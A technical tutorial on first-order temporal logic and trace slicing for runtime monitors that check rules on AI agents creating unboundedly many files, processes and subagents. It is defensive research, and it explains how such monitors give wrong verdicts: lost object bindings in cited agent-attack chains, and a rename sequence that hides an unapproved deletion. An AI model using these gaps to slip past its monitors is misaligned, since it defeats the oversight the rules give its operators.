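# First-order temporal logic and trace slicing for monitoring agents that create unboundedly many objects

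## Why a fixed list of propositions cannot follow objects created during a run

First-order temporal logic and trace slicing are two ways of checking rules on a computer system that keeps creating new objects while it runs, such as files, user accounts, processes and copies of itself. Both belong to runtime verification, which compares a record of what a system did with a formal statement of what it should do. Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues present runtime verification in *Introduction to Runtime Verification* as a lightweight complement to exhaustive methods. It covers only one run at a time but can be very precise about that run.

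The oldest techniques in the field use a fixed list of true-or-false statements about the system. But many rules apply to each object separately, and nobody can list the objects before the run creates them.

### Events, traces and monitors

An event is a named action with data values, for example delete(f1). An object is anything the system can create and later act on, and an identifier such as f1 stands for it in the record. A trace is the time-ordered sequence of events from one run, and each position in the sequence is a time-point. Some traces hold a set of events at each time-point, but the examples below hold one. Bartocci and colleagues point out that the choice of events limits which properties anyone can describe afterwards. For example, if the record leaves out which file an action touched, no formula can recover that information.

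A rule is a requirement in ordinary language, and a formula is that requirement written in logic. A monitor is a program that reads a trace, live or from a log, and reports violations.

This section's running example is the rule "delete no file without an earlier approval for that file". It is a safety rule in the technical sense that every violation happens at a definite time-point and nothing afterwards can repair it. Logicians call the trace up to that time-point a bad prefix. "Close every file you open" is not a safety rule, because an open file can always be closed later. It becomes a safety rule if it has a deadline, such as "within an hour".

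The usual language for such rules is linear temporal logic (LTL). Its formulas combine propositions, each true or false at a given time-point, with "and", "not", "if ... then" (written →) and temporal operators. Five temporal operators matter here, and the formulas below spell them out because notation differs between tools.

| Operator | Holds at a time-point when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| always φ | φ holds there and at every later time-point | The disk never fills up: always (not disk_full) |
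| eventually φ | φ holds there or at some later time-point | The backup finishes sooner or later: eventually backup_done |
| previous φ | a time-point comes immediately before, and φ holds at it | The last event was a login: previous login |
| once φ | φ holds there or at some earlier time-point | The user has accepted the terms: once terms_accepted |
| φ since ψ | ψ held at some time-point up to now, and φ has held at every one after it | The user logged in and has not logged out: (not logout) since login |

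"Always" and "eventually" refer to the future, and the other three refer to the past. A monitor can decide "once approved" immediately from what has already happened, but "eventually closed" may remain undecided for as long as the run lasts.

### One approval, two files

With two propositions, "approved" and "deleted", the obvious formula for the approval rule is

always (deleted → once approved).

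In a run with two events, approve(f1) and then delete(f2), the implication holds at both time-points. At the first, "deleted" is false. At the second, "deleted" is true, but so is "once approved", because f1 was approved one step earlier. The monitor therefore reports no violation, even though nobody approved f2, because it counts the approval of f1 as approval for deleting f2.

No formula over the propositions "approved" and "deleted" can check that each deleted object was approved first. The good run approve(f1), delete(f1) and the bad run approve(f1), delete(f2) both produce the sequence "approved", "deleted", so any formula must give them the same verdict. The stricter formula always (deleted → previous approved), which requires an approval immediately before each deletion, still accepts the bad run. It also rejects the good run approve(f1), approve(f2), delete(f1), delete(f2) at the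 fourth event, because the event just before it is a deletion.

The same loss of detail occurs in practice. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded runs of AI agents through a monitor, including runs from STAC, a collection of 483 attacks that chain together individually harmless tool calls. For their most general rules, they dropped each action's arguments and kept only its class and the chain number. Chain 395, which consists of a database search, a read, a confirmation for deletion and a deletion, was reduced to two events, an approval and a destructive action, both labelled 395. The monitor reports no violation because the approval came first, and it would report none even if the confirmation had concerned a different record. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that precision requires binding the approval to the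 specific object.

In customer service, the policy "authenticate the user before opening an order" must check who owns the order as well as the sequence of calls. Otherwise, a customer who has proved her own identity could read a stranger's order. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, therefore write the condition so that the user found by the earlier lookup must own the order in the later call.

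### A copy of each proposition for every file

For two files there is a simple repair. Replace "approved" by approved_f1 and approved_f2, do the same for "deleted", and require both

always (deleted_f1 → once approved_f1) and always (deleted_f2 → once approved_f2).

Deleting f2 now violates the second formula. Covering k files takes 2k propositions and k formulas of the same shape. A short script can generate these, but it must be given k. LTL formulas and traces can use only propositions from a set fixed in advance, so a file that the agent creates an hour into the run has no proposition.

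If the list has a fixed number of spare places, say a thousand, and they are assigned to files in order of creation, the rule covers only the first thousand files. An agent that creates many temporary files may exceed that number without any intent to evade the rule.

The number of objects a tool-using AI agent will create is hard to fix in advance. In May 2026 Anthropic launched dynamic workflows, a feature of its programming agent Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code*, the model plans how to divide the work based on the user's prompt and writes a script that runs tens to hundreds of subagents in one session. One developer used the feature to port Bun, a JavaScript runtime, from one programming language to another. Hundreds of agents worked in parallel and wrote a new file for each old one, about 750,000 lines in all. Both the agents and the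 files are objects created during the run. According to Trilogy AI's *Claude Code's Dynamic Workflows*, a run can have at most a thousand subagents, so an author could in principle reserve a place in the list for each, but this limit does not cap the number of files they write.

### Counting the states

The limit also follows from how the monitor works, regardless of how the propositions are named. As Havelund, Peled and Ulus recall in *First Order Temporal Logic Monitoring with BDDs*, standard methods translate a propositional temporal formula into a finite automaton, which then serves as the monitor. The automaton has a fixed, finite number of states, moves between them as events arrive, and retains nothing of the past except its current state.

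Suppose an automaton monitors the approval rule for k files. Any subset of the files may be approved, so there are 2^k possible sets of approved files. If A and B are two different sets, at least one file belongs to only one of them, say A. Consider two traces, one that approves exactly the files in A and one that approves exactly those in B, and suppose both then delete that file. The deletion is allowed in the first trace and a violation in the second. If the automaton were in the same state after both sets of approvals, it would give the same verdict on both deletions, and one verdict would be wrong. The automaton therefore needs a different state for each of the 2^k sets.

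For k = 3 the sets are: no file, f1 alone, f2 alone, f3 alone, f1 and f2, f1 and f3, f2 and f3, and all three. That makes eight states, plus one more if the monitor must record that a violation has occurred. No two of the eight can be merged, because some deletion is a violation in one and allowed in the other. If "f1 and f2" shared a state with "f1 and f3", for instance, the monitor would give the same verdict on delete(f2) in both cases, and one of those verdicts would be wrong.

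For k = 20 files, the count is 2^20 = 1,048,576, so an automaton with a million states is already too small. For any number of states N, some k makes 2^k larger than N, so no finite automaton works for every k.

A program that keeps one yes-or-no mark for each of twenty files has about a million possible states but needs only twenty bits of memory. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of files, while storage grows only linearly. No fixed amount of storage is enough, however, because k files need at least k bits and k has no upper limit. *Efficient runtime verification of first-order temporal properties* draws the same contrast between propositional monitoring, which requires only a fixed amount of memory, and monitoring with data values, which may have to store more and more of those values as the trace grows. Bauer, Küster and Vegliach (2013) explain in *From propositional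 to first-order monitoring* that for some formulas this growth is unavoidable whatever the method. A better algorithm can store the approvals more compactly, but it still has to store them.

### Variables in the logic, or a monitor for each object

One remedy changes the language. First-order logic has variables that stand for data values, and quantifiers such as "for every". With them a single formula covers any number of files:

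for every f: always (delete(f) → once approve(f)).

On the run approve(f1), delete(f2), the monitor looks for an earlier approval of f2, finds none, and reports a violation for f2.

Havelund and colleagues give a neighbouring example that shows what the temporal operators add once variables are available. The formula "for every f, close(f) → once open(f)" forbids closing a file that was never open, but it lets an agent open a file once and close it twice. Their stricter version is

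for every f: close(f) → previous ((not close(f)) since open(f)).

In the trace open(a), close(a), close(a), the part of the formula after "previous" is evaluated at time-point 1 for the second event. There, open(a) has just occurred, so the first closing is allowed. For the third event, that part is evaluated at time-point 2, where a has been closed since it was opened, so the formula correctly fails.

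First-order formulas require more work from the monitor, which has to store the name of every file that was ever open even for the simpler formula. Negation adds another difficulty because "not close(f)" holds for an infinite set of names: every name except those in the current event, including names that have not appeared yet. Peled and Havelund (2018), in *Runtime Verification*, call the first-order case "drastically more challenging" than the propositional one. The rules in the next section use metric first-order temporal logic, which also adds time limits.

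The other remedy, trace slicing, keeps the logic propositional and runs many monitors. The approval rule for a single file needs only two states besides an alarm, "not yet approved" and "approved". The program therefore starts a new two-state monitor whenever a new identifier appears in the trace, and passes it only the events that mention that identifier. Twenty such monitors have 2^20 joint configurations, exactly the number the counting argument requires, and a twenty-first file adds one more small monitor. Total memory still grows with the number of files, but nobody has to know that number in advance. Havelund and colleagues say that systems of this kind monitor very efficiently but limit which rules one can express.

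*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026), a recent tool for AI agents, has quantifiers in its language but evaluates them by substitution. It collects the relevant values from the trace, puts each into the formula, and checks the resulting formulas one by one. *MENTOR* (2026), a system that vets an agent's tool calls, uses LTL for the order of the calls and puts limits on argument values, possibly from unbounded domains, in separate constraints for a solver. Order and values are easy to check separately in a rule such as "look up the customer before any refund, and refund at most 100 dollars", but not in the approval rule, where the file in one call must match the file in an earlier one.

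### Stating, checking and proving

Stating a rule, checking it on an observed trace, and proving it for all possible traces are separate tasks, and being able to do one does not mean being able to do the others.

Stating is a matter of expressive power. Two propositions cannot state the approval rule, and a quantified formula can.

Checking concerns one trace, and for LTL it is easy once the trace is finished. Bauer and colleagues cite an algorithm whose running time is proportional to the length of the formula and to the length of the trace. An unfinished trace is harder to check because some rules cannot be refuted while the agent is still working. Elkoussy and Perez give an example that their language can state, "every opened file must eventually be closed". No sequence of events can refute this rule during the run, so they postpone the verdict on such rules until the run ends.

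A monitor can also be designed to report a violation as soon as no continuation of the trace could satisfy the formula, which requires reasoning about every possible future. An algorithm for this exists in LTL, though it can require a lot of computation in the worst case. With quantifiers, Bauer and colleagues prove the problem undecidable, which means that no algorithm answers it correctly for every formula and trace. Part of the difficulty is that every trace violates a self-contradictory formula, so the violation is certain before the first event. A monitor that always reported violations at the earliest moment would therefore have to recognise every contradiction. Basin, Krstić and colleagues note in *Correct and Efficient Policy Monitoring, a Retrospective* that this is also undecidable for metric first-order temporal logic. Working monitors therefore restrict the formulas they accept,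 and they may report a violation somewhat after it becomes certain.

A log of a million events with no unapproved deletion does not show that the agent will never make one. Proving that the agent always obeys the rule requires a description of everything it could do and an argument that covers all of it. Model checking does this automatically for LTL when the description has finitely many states. A system that can always create another file has infinitely many states, so the standard algorithm does not apply without changes.

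## Writing a rule that quantifies over objects

Checking a rule and proving it both start from a formula. Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) combines variables and quantifiers with time limits on the temporal operators, and its definition fits in one table. In practice, most mistakes come from putting a quantifier in the wrong place or assuming that one name always refers to one object.

### A log and four rules

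An agent creates four files and deletes two of them. The number after each @ is a time-stamp, and nothing happens at time 5.

```
@0 create(f1)
@1 create(f2)
@2 approve(f1)
@3 delete(f1)
@4 create(f3)
@6 create(f4)
@7 delete(f2)
```

Four rules apply to the agent:

- Approval rule: delete an object only if someone approved it earlier.
- Deadline rule: delete every object within 5 time units of its creation.
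- Limit rule: keep at most two objects live at any moment.
- Descent rule: no descendant of a revoked process may act.

The agent breaks the first three rules. It deletes f2 at @7 without approval. That deletion is also late, because the agent created f2 at @1 and had to delete it by time 6. At @6, the three files f2, f3 and f4 are live at once. The descent rule concerns processes, which this log does not contain, so testing it requires a separate trace.

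### What each operator means

At each time-point i, a trace has a whole-number time-stamp τᵢ and a finite set of events. Time-stamps never decrease and eventually pass any given number, but several time-points may share the same time-stamp. A valuation v assigns a data value to each variable, for example o = f2. A term t is a variable or a constant, and v(t) is its value. In their retrospective, Basin and colleagues define when a formula holds at time-point i under v, with one clause per operator. The definition assumes an endless trace, and any real log is the beginning of one.

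| Formula | Holds at time-point i under v when |
|---|---|
| p(t₁, …, tₙ) | the event p(v(t₁), …, v(tₙ)) is in the set of events at i |
| t₁ = t₂ | v(t₁) and v(t₂) are the same value (similarly for < and ≤) |
| not φ | φ does not hold at i under v |
| φ or ψ | at least one of φ and ψ holds at i under v |
| exists x: φ | φ holds at i for some value of x, with all other variables as in v |
| previous[a,b] φ | time-point i − 1 exists, τᵢ − τᵢ₋₁ lies in [a,b], and φ holds at i − 1 |
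| next[a,b] φ | τᵢ₊₁ − τᵢ lies in [a,b], and φ holds at i + 1 |
| φ since[a,b] ψ | for some j ≤ i, ψ holds at j, τᵢ − τⱼ lies in [a,b], and φ holds at every k with j < k ≤ i |
| φ until[a,b] ψ | for some j ≥ i, ψ holds at j, τⱼ − τᵢ lies in [a,b], and φ holds at every k with i ≤ k < j |

The other operators are abbreviations. "And" and "→" come from "not" and "or" in the usual way, and "for every x: φ" means not exists x: not φ. With "true" for a formula that always holds, such as 0 = 0,

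- once[a,b] φ means true since[a,b] φ
- eventually[a,b] φ means true until[a,b] φ
- historically[a,b] φ means not once[a,b] not φ
- always[a,b] φ means not eventually[a,b] not φ.

An operator without an interval has the interval from 0 to infinity, which gives back the LTL versions.

On the log, the formula (not delete(f1)) since create(f1) holds at @2 because create(f1) occurs at @0, which serves as time-point j, and delete(f1) does not occur at @1 or @2. The formula fails at @3 because delete(f1) occurs there.

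Intervals measure clock time, while "previous" and "next" move by one time-point, however much time that takes. At @6, the formula previous create(f3) holds because f3 was created at the time-point just before. But previous[0,1] create(f3) fails at @6 because two time units have passed since then.

Some papers use intervals that exclude their right endpoint. For example, *Runtime Monitoring of Metric First-order Temporal Properties* (Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues, 2008) uses [0,6) to require that a value stored in one program variable reach another within 5 time units. With whole-number time-stamps, [0,6) is the same as [0,5].

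### Values, events and existing objects

MFOTL has a single infinite domain of values, which is the same at every time-point. *Verified First-Order Monitoring with Recursive Rules* (Zingg, Krstić and colleagues) extends VeriMon, a monitor whose domain consists of integers, floating-point numbers and strings. The string f3 therefore belongs to the domain at @0, four time units before the agent creates a file with that name. *Metric First-order Temporal Logic with Complex Data Types* adds records, lists and trees, with a monitor that reads JSON traces directly.

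Creation adds nothing to the domain. It is an event like any other: create(f3) holds at @4 and nowhere else. As *Monitoring Data-aware Temporal Properties (Extended Version)* (2026) puts it, predicates in this kind of monitoring model events rather than facts. If the author wants a lasting fact such as "f3 exists", the formula has to build it out of events, as the earlier formula for open files did:

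live(o) = (not delete(o)) since create(o).

Quantifiers range over the whole domain, including names that no event ever mentions. This matters as soon as a rule speaks of "every file". Consider a log with two events, @0 create(f1) and @1 approve(f1). At @1 every existing file has its approval. Yet the formula

for every o: once approve(o)

is false there, and false at every time-point of every log, because only finitely many approvals can have happened and the domain is infinite. The intended formula is

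for every o: live(o) → once approve(o).

With "exists", the restriction takes "and" instead of "→", as in exists o: (live(o) and not once approve(o)). With →, any name that isn't live would make the formula true. A rule that starts from an event, such as for every o: delete(o) → …, needs no such restriction, because delete(o) is already false for every name outside the current event.

Other logics build the restriction into the quantifier. Caltech's *DejaVu* (2020), a monitor for a first-order logic of the past, has both restricted and unrestricted quantifiers. Lower-case "exists" and "forall" range over values seen so far, while capitalised "Exists" and "Forall" range over the infinite domain. The values seen so far can still include objects that are not live. At @3 of the running log, for example, the monitor has seen f1 and f2, but only f2 is live.

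In *Specification and verification of a linear-time logic for graph transformation* (2023), quantifiers range over the elements of the current state, and a separate relation links each element to its counterparts in the next state. An example in *A Presheaf Semantics for Quantified Temporal Logics* (2021) discards one process at each step and merges the two channels it connected, so the merged channel is the counterpart of both earlier ones. MFOTL has no such relation and treats f1 as the same value wherever it occurs and as a different value from f9. If one identifier can name different objects over time, or two identifiers can name the same object, whoever writes the rule has to express that in the formula.

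### The approval and deadline rules

The approval rule needs only the formula from the previous section, here with "always" in front:

always for every o: delete(o) → once approve(o).

It accepts the deletion at @3 and fails at @7 for o = f2.

The operator `once` includes the present, so if the log records `approve(f1)` and `delete(f1)` at the same time-point, the formula accepts the deletion, even though events at one time-point have no order. An author who wants to require approval at a strictly earlier time-point writes `previous once approve(o)`.

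A bare "violated" would be of little use to whoever has to find the file. Monitors therefore usually evaluate the negation, and leave the variable free:

delete(o) and not once approve(o).

Each valuation that satisfies this formula represents a violation and identifies the object involved. *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) describes a monitor that works this way and prints the time-stamp and the satisfying values, here @7 and f2.

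The deadline rule looks ahead:

always for every o: create(o) → eventually[0,5] delete(o).

File f1 exists for three time units and satisfies the rule. File f2 exists for six and violates it. The violation occurs at @1, where the agent created the file, but a monitor can establish it only at @7, because until then another time-point with time-stamp 6 could still contain the deletion. The log ends before the deadlines for f3 and f4, which are 9 and 11.

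Whether a tool also reports f3 and f4 depends on its settings. By default, MonPoly assumes that nothing happens after the log ends and appends one more time-point with the largest possible time-stamp, so it would report both. The author may want this for a finished run, but if the log is an excerpt from a run still going on, the two reports are false alarms. An option turns off the extra time-point.

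Rewriting the deadline rule with a past operator, as delete(o) → once[0,5] create(o), lets a monitor give verdicts immediately, but the new rule only checks objects that the agent deletes. It still catches f2 on the running log. On the trace @0 create(f1), @10 create(f2), however, it is never violated, although f1 is five units overdue by time 10.

### Counting live objects

Quantifiers alone can express the limit rule, at the price of one variable more than the limit:

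always not exists a, b, c: (live(a) and live(b) and live(c) and a ≠ b and a ≠ c and b ≠ c).

For a limit of 100 this takes 101 variables and 5,050 inequalities. Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues (2015), in *Monitoring of temporal first-order properties with aggregations*, extend MFOTL with counts, sums, averages, minima and maxima, modelled on the database language SQL. In the notation of the later retrospective, the limit rule becomes

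always for every c: (c ← CNT(o) live(o)) → c ≤ 2.

The bracketed part holds when c equals the number of values o for which live(o) holds. The count changes over the log as follows.

| Time-stamp | Event | Live objects | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| @0 | create(f1) | f1 | 1 |
| @1 | create(f2) | f1, f2 | 2 |
| @2 | approve(f1) | f1, f2 | 2 |
| @3 | delete(f1) | f2 | 1 |
| @4 | create(f3) | f2, f3 | 2 |
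| @6 | create(f4) | f2, f3, f4 | 3 |
| @7 | delete(f2) | f3, f4 | 2 |

The rule fails at @6 and nowhere else.

In general, y ← Ω(t; g) φ groups the valuations that satisfy φ by the values of the variables g, then applies an operation Ω, such as SUM, to the values of t in each group, taking one value per valuation. Two events that give rise to the same valuation therefore contribute only one value.

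The MonPoly paper has an example from fraud detection, in which no user may withdraw more than $10,000 within 30 days. Alice withdraws $6,000 on day 10 and again $6,000 on day 30. On day 30, the formula once[0,30] withdraw(u, a) holds for u = Alice and a = 6000. That is one valuation, although two events make it true, so the sum is 6,000 and the fraud goes unnoticed. The remedy is a built-in predicate tp(i), which holds when i is the number of the current time-point:

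s ← SUM(a; u) once[0,30] (withdraw(u, a) and tp(i)).

Now the two withdrawals differ in i, so the sum is 12,000 and MonPoly reports Alice. The predicate has to be inside "once", because outside it i would be the current time-point for both withdrawals and they would merge again. Two identical withdrawals at the same time-point still merge, because each time-point holds a set of events. Only a transaction number in the event can separate them.

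Unlike SQL, the logic does not keep duplicates. Basin and colleagues considered keeping them in the aggregation paper but found no satisfactory definition. If a valuation satisfies both halves of "φ or ψ", its multiplicity could be the larger of the two or their sum, and some standard logical laws fail depending on the choice. Multiplicity is even harder to define for "not φ".

Merging is correct for the limit rule, since each file should be counted once however many events mention it. It is wrong for a rule against more than one deletion per hour, where every deletion should be counted. The trace @0 create(f1), @1 delete(f1), @2 create(f1), @3 delete(f1) contains two deletions, but only one object o satisfies once delete(o).

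Empty groups are a further trap. Without grouping variables, a count over nothing is 0. With them, a group that has no members does not appear at all. Suppose every user must have at least one backup, and the author writes

for every u, c: (c ← CNT(b; u) once backup(u, b)) → c ≥ 1.

If a trace's only event is `register(alice)`, Alice has no backup, but the formula reports nothing because it forms no group for her. No trace can violate the formula. The rule can be written without a count, as `once register(u) → exists b: once backup(u, b)`.

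### Ancestry and recursive definitions

For the descent rule, let spawn(x, y) mean that process x starts process y, and consider this trace:

```
@0 spawn(p1, p2)
@1 spawn(p2, p3)
@2 spawn(p3, p4)
@3 revoke(p1)
@4 act(p4)
```

The last event is a violation because p4 is a great-grandchild of p1. The formula `once spawn(x, y)` covers children, and `exists z: (once spawn(x, z) and once spawn(z, y))` covers grandchildren, but a rule built from these two misses p4. Each further generation needs another variable, so a formula written this way covers only a fixed number of generations, while processes can spawn to any depth.

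First-order logic cannot define "connected by a chain of any length", and Zingg and colleagues conjecture that MFOTL cannot either. *An extension of first-order LTL with rules with application to runtime verification* shows a comparable gap in first-order LTL. Both close it by letting a definition refer to itself:

desc(x, y) := spawn(x, y)
or previous desc(x, y)
or exists z: ((previous desc(x, z)) and spawn(z, y)).

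Process y descends from x if x has just spawned it, if it already descended from x at the time-point before, or if some known descendant z of x has just spawned it. At @0 the relation contains (p1, p2). At @1 it gains (p2, p3), and also (p1, p3), because p2 was already a descendant of p1. At @2 it gains (p3, p4), (p2, p4) and (p1, p4). The descent rule is then

always for every x, y: (act(y) and once revoke(x)) → not desc(x, y),

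which fails at @4 for x = p1 and y = p4. It lets p1 itself go on acting. If revocation should stop the process as well as its descendants, the author adds act(y) → not once revoke(y).

Self-reference needs a restriction, since a definition such as p := not p has no solution. VeriMon requires every recursive use to refer strictly to the past. The value at each time-point then depends only on earlier time-points, so exactly one relation fits the definition. DejaVu accepts a recursive rule only if its self-reference is under "previous". VeriMon also accepts, for example, "once" with an interval that excludes 0, and it allows time-limited future operators elsewhere in the definition. Zingg and colleagues use such a definition to trace an intrusion through a network: a host is tainted if a chain of messages leads to it from a given address range and every host on the chain raises an alert within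 an hour of receiving its message.

The definition of desc can miss descendants because it extends a chain only at its newest end. If the log contains spawn(p2, p3) at @0 and spawn(p1, p2) at @1, perhaps because two machines delivered their records in the wrong order, the monitor never derives (p1, p3). Zingg and colleagues give a longer definition that also attaches a new event at the front of a known chain or between two known chains. Both versions assume one event per time-point.

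Recursion is useful for more than ancestry. The DejaVu manual describes a spacecraft radio that may send telemetry only over channels that are on, where toggle(x) switches channel x both on and off. Whether a channel is on depends on whether it has been toggled an odd number of times, which, according to the manual, past-time LTL cannot express without rules. VeriMon also has non-recursive definitions, which add no expressive power but let an author define live(o) once and use it in several places, and the monitor evaluates it only once.

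### Formulas that give the wrong verdict

Suppose a rule demands that at least one object be live at every moment, say one backup. Two formulas suggest themselves:

always exists o: live(o)

exists o: always live(o).

The running log satisfies the first formula at all seven time-points. It violates the second, where moving the quantifier across "always" means that the same backup must be live at every time-point, not just some backup at each one. No file meets this requirement, since the agent deletes f1 at @3 and the other three files do not exist at @0.

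The MonPoly paper discusses a related slip, in a rule that a manager must approve each published report within six days. Take the trace @0 publish(r1), @1 approve(alice, r1), which obeys the rule. The formula

for every r, m: publish(r) → eventually[0,6] approve(m, r)

fails on it for m = bob, and for every other value except alice, since it requires everyone's approval. The quantifier for the manager belongs inside: publish(r) → eventually[0,6] exists m: approve(m, r). MonPoly cannot even list the infinitely many violations of the wrong version, but which formulas a tool accepts is a separate matter from which formulas are right.

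An approval can also come loose from its object, even in a logic with variables. The formula

for every o: delete(o) → once exists p: approve(p)

accepts the deletion of f2 on the running log, because someone approved f1 at @2. It repeats the propositional mistake in first-order notation. A shared variable does not guarantee safety either, if it stands for the wrong thing, such as the chain number in the general rules of Kekatos and colleagues.

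Names cause subtler trouble. An agent may delete a file and create a new one under the same name:

```
@0 create(f1)
@1 approve(f1)
@2 delete(f1)
@3 create(f1)
@4 delete(f1)
```

Nobody approved the second file, yet the approval formula accepts its deletion, since approve(f1) did occur once. A version that cancels approval at each new creation is

always for every o: delete(o) → ((not create(o)) since approve(o)).

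It fails at @4 because the creation at @3 comes between the approval and the deletion. It gives the same verdicts as before on the running log.

The definition of live(o) handles reuse because "since" can start again from the latest creation. The alternative formula (once create(o)) and not once delete(o) fails because it stays false for f1 after the deletion at @2, even when a new f1 exists at @3. If an agent created, deleted and re-created a thousand files, the count under this formula would be zero instead of a thousand.

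Renaming breaks the link in the other direction. On the trace @0 create(f1), @1 approve(f1), @2 rename(f1, f9), @3 delete(f9), both approval formulas report f9, although it is the approved file under a new name. The limit rule suffers as well, since f1 remains live after the file is gone. A false alarm is at least visible. The next trace hides a real violation:

```
@0 create(f1)
@1 create(f2)
@2 approve(f2)
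@3 rename(f2, f8)
@4 rename(f1, f2)
@5 delete(f2)
```

The agent moves the approved file out of the way, gives its name to the other one, and deletes that. Both approval formulas accept the deletion, because f2 has an approval and no create(f2) follows it. A recursive definition can make the approval travel with the file:

approved(o) := approve(o)
or exists p: (rename(p, o) and previous approved(p))
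or ((previous approved(o)) and not create(o) and not exists q: (rename(o, q) or rename(q, o))).

The second line transfers an approval to the new name. The third keeps the approval only while nobody creates a new file under that name, renames the file to something else, or renames another file to that name. After @3 the approved name is f8, so delete(f2) at @5 violates the rule delete(o) → approved(o). In the first trace, the approval passes to f9, so the false alarm disappears. This works only if the log records renames.

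The rule's author has to decide whether approval to delete a file extends to its copies. If it does, the definition of approved(o) needs another line for copy(p, o). If a process copies itself, the descent rule must treat the copying event as a kind of spawn. Otherwise, a revocation that would have stopped a child process would not stop the copy.

The cleaner remedy is to use an identifier that the system never reuses or changes, such as a number assigned at creation, and to make the file name an ordinary second argument. The first approval formula is then correct as written, but someone still has to decide what receives such a number. *SoK* (Heinzl and Nissl, 2026), a survey of intrusion detection from computer audit logs, lists the identification of entities across processes and hosts among the often unstated assumptions behind detectors.

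The choice of what identifies an object can change the number of objects several times over. *How Far Should We Need to Go* (2026) reports an evaluation of such detectors on industrial data, where identifying each network socket by its destination address alone gave 4,463 objects, and adding the port number gave 24,623. On that data, a rule that allows a program at most 10,000 different sockets passes if sockets are identified by address alone but fails if the port number is included.

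## Checking a rule for contradictions before any run, and when this is undecidable

A rule can give the right verdict on every test log and still be impossible to obey together with another rule. Before the agent runs, the rule author can ask four questions about the formulas, each of which can be framed as a satisfiability check. A formula is satisfiable if at least one trace makes it true at the first time-point.

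| Question | Formula to test | Answer if it is satisfiable |
|---|---|---|
| Can the agent obey φ? | φ | yes |
| Can the agent violate φ? | not φ | yes |
| Can it obey φ and ψ together? | φ and ψ | yes |
| Does φ imply ψ? | φ and not ψ | no |

No trace can violate the backup formula from the previous section, so it fails the second test. The approval formula with "since" implies the one with "once", so an author who adopts the stricter version can drop the other.

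Conflicts are harder to see. Suppose someone adds a waiting rule to the approval and deadline rules, so that nobody may approve an object within 6 time units of its creation.

always for every o: approve(o) → not once[0,6] create(o)

The agent must delete each file within 5 time units of creating it, may delete only approved files, and cannot get an approval that soon after creation. The trace @0 approve(f1), @1 create(f1), @2 delete(f1) satisfies all three formulas because the approval comes before the file exists. The stricter approval formula, delete(o) → ((not create(o)) since approve(o)), closes this gap by requiring that the file has not been created since its approval. Every trace that contains a creation then violates at least one of the rules.

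Testing the three rules alone for satisfiability would still reveal no contradiction, because a trace without events satisfies all of them. The rule writer has to add a requirement that the agent do some work, here `eventually exists o: create(o)`, and test it together with the three rules.

An algorithm can check LTL rules for contradictions by testing satisfiability. This problem is PSPACE-complete, so the memory needed grows at most polynomially with the length of the formula, though the running time may grow exponentially. No algorithm works for every formula once the logic allows quantifiers over objects.

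### Objects as columns, time-points as rows

The usual proof uses square tiles that have a colour on each edge and cannot be rotated. Given a finite set of tile types, the tiling problem asks whether copies of them can fill an infinite grid with columns 0, 1, 2, … and rows 0, 1, 2, …, so that touching edges have the same colour. No algorithm solves this problem, roughly because tiles can simulate a computer. One row represents the computer's memory, and the colours force the row above to represent the memory one step later, so a tiling exists exactly if the program runs forever.

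To translate a set of tiles into a formula, let each object be a column and each time-point a row. The event t(x) places a tile of type t in column x at the current time-point, and right(x, y) means that column y is immediately to the right of column x. Let H contain the pairs (s, t) for which t may stand to the right of s, and V the pairs for which t may stand above s. Five formulas describe a tiling:

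1. for every x: exists y: right(x, y)
2. always for every x, y: right(x, y) → next right(x, y)
3. always for every x: t(x) for exactly one tile type t
4. always for every x, y: right(x, y) → (s(x) and t(y)) for some (s, t) in H
5. always for every x: (s(x) and next t(x)) for some (s, t) in V.

The set of tile types is finite, so "for exactly one" and "for some" abbreviate finite lists joined by "and" and "or". On a chessboard, for example, H and V both contain (black, white) and (white, black), so the right-hand side of formula 4 becomes (black(x) and white(y)) or (white(x) and black(y)).

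If a tiling exists, a trace that follows it row by row satisfies all five formulas. Conversely, any trace that satisfies them gives a tiling. By formula 1, any object c₀ has a right neighbour c₁, which has a right neighbour c₂, and so on. Formula 2 keeps these links in place at all later time-points. The tile of cᵢ at time-point j can therefore go in column i and row j, since formula 4 ensures that it matches the tile to its right and formula 5 ensures that it matches the tile above. An algorithm for satisfiability would thus solve the tiling problem.

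These formulas need infinitely many events at each time-point, one tile for every object, whereas a trace in MFOTL has only finitely many. An agent that creates one object at a time removes the difficulty. Let it create exactly one object at each time-point, never the same one twice, and define

right(x, y) := once (create(y) and previous create(x)).

Formulas 1 and 2 are then unnecessary, and formulas 3 and 5 apply only to objects created so far. The tiles now fill a triangle, with one column in the first row, two in the second, and so on. The triangle contains squares of every size, and tiles that can fill squares of every size can also fill the whole grid, so the new formulas are satisfiable exactly when a tiling exists. Bauer and colleagues give a shorter proof for traces with finite events. Trakhtenbrot proved that it is undecidable whether an ordinary first-order sentence has a finite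 model, and they reduce this problem to satisfiability in their logic.

### Why a recurring tile is worse than the halting problem

A program can at least detect when a set of tiles cannot tile the grid. In that case, some finite square cannot be tiled either, and a program that tries ever larger squares will eventually find it. The halting problem is one-sided in the same way, because anyone who runs a program that halts will eventually see it halt.

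One more formula removes this advantage:

exists x: always eventually t₀(x).

The recurring tiling problem requires some column to contain the tile t₀ infinitely often. No finite square can refute this, since t₀ may appear further up. *Tiling problems and complexity of logics* states both versions of the problem and classifies the recurring one as Σ¹₁-complete. Even a device that could answer every halting question could not solve a Σ¹₁-complete problem. So no proof system can derive all valid formulas of the logic. If one could, a program could list every contradiction by searching through the proofs, which the hardness result rules out.

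Restricting the vocabulary does not make the check decidable. *Algorithmic properties of first-order modal logics of linear Kripke frames* (2021) starts from a similar encoding with only two variables and reduces its vocabulary to one single-argument predicate and one proposition. Earlier encodings used both "next" and "always", but Rybakov and Shkatov need only one temporal operator.

Rules that compare whole runs can encode the same grid. HyperLTL extends LTL with quantifiers over traces, and *HyperLTL Satisfiability is Σ¹₁-complete* (2021) represents each column of the grid as a trace. A proposition that holds only at time i identifies the trace for column i.

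### Late reports, and logs that are already complete

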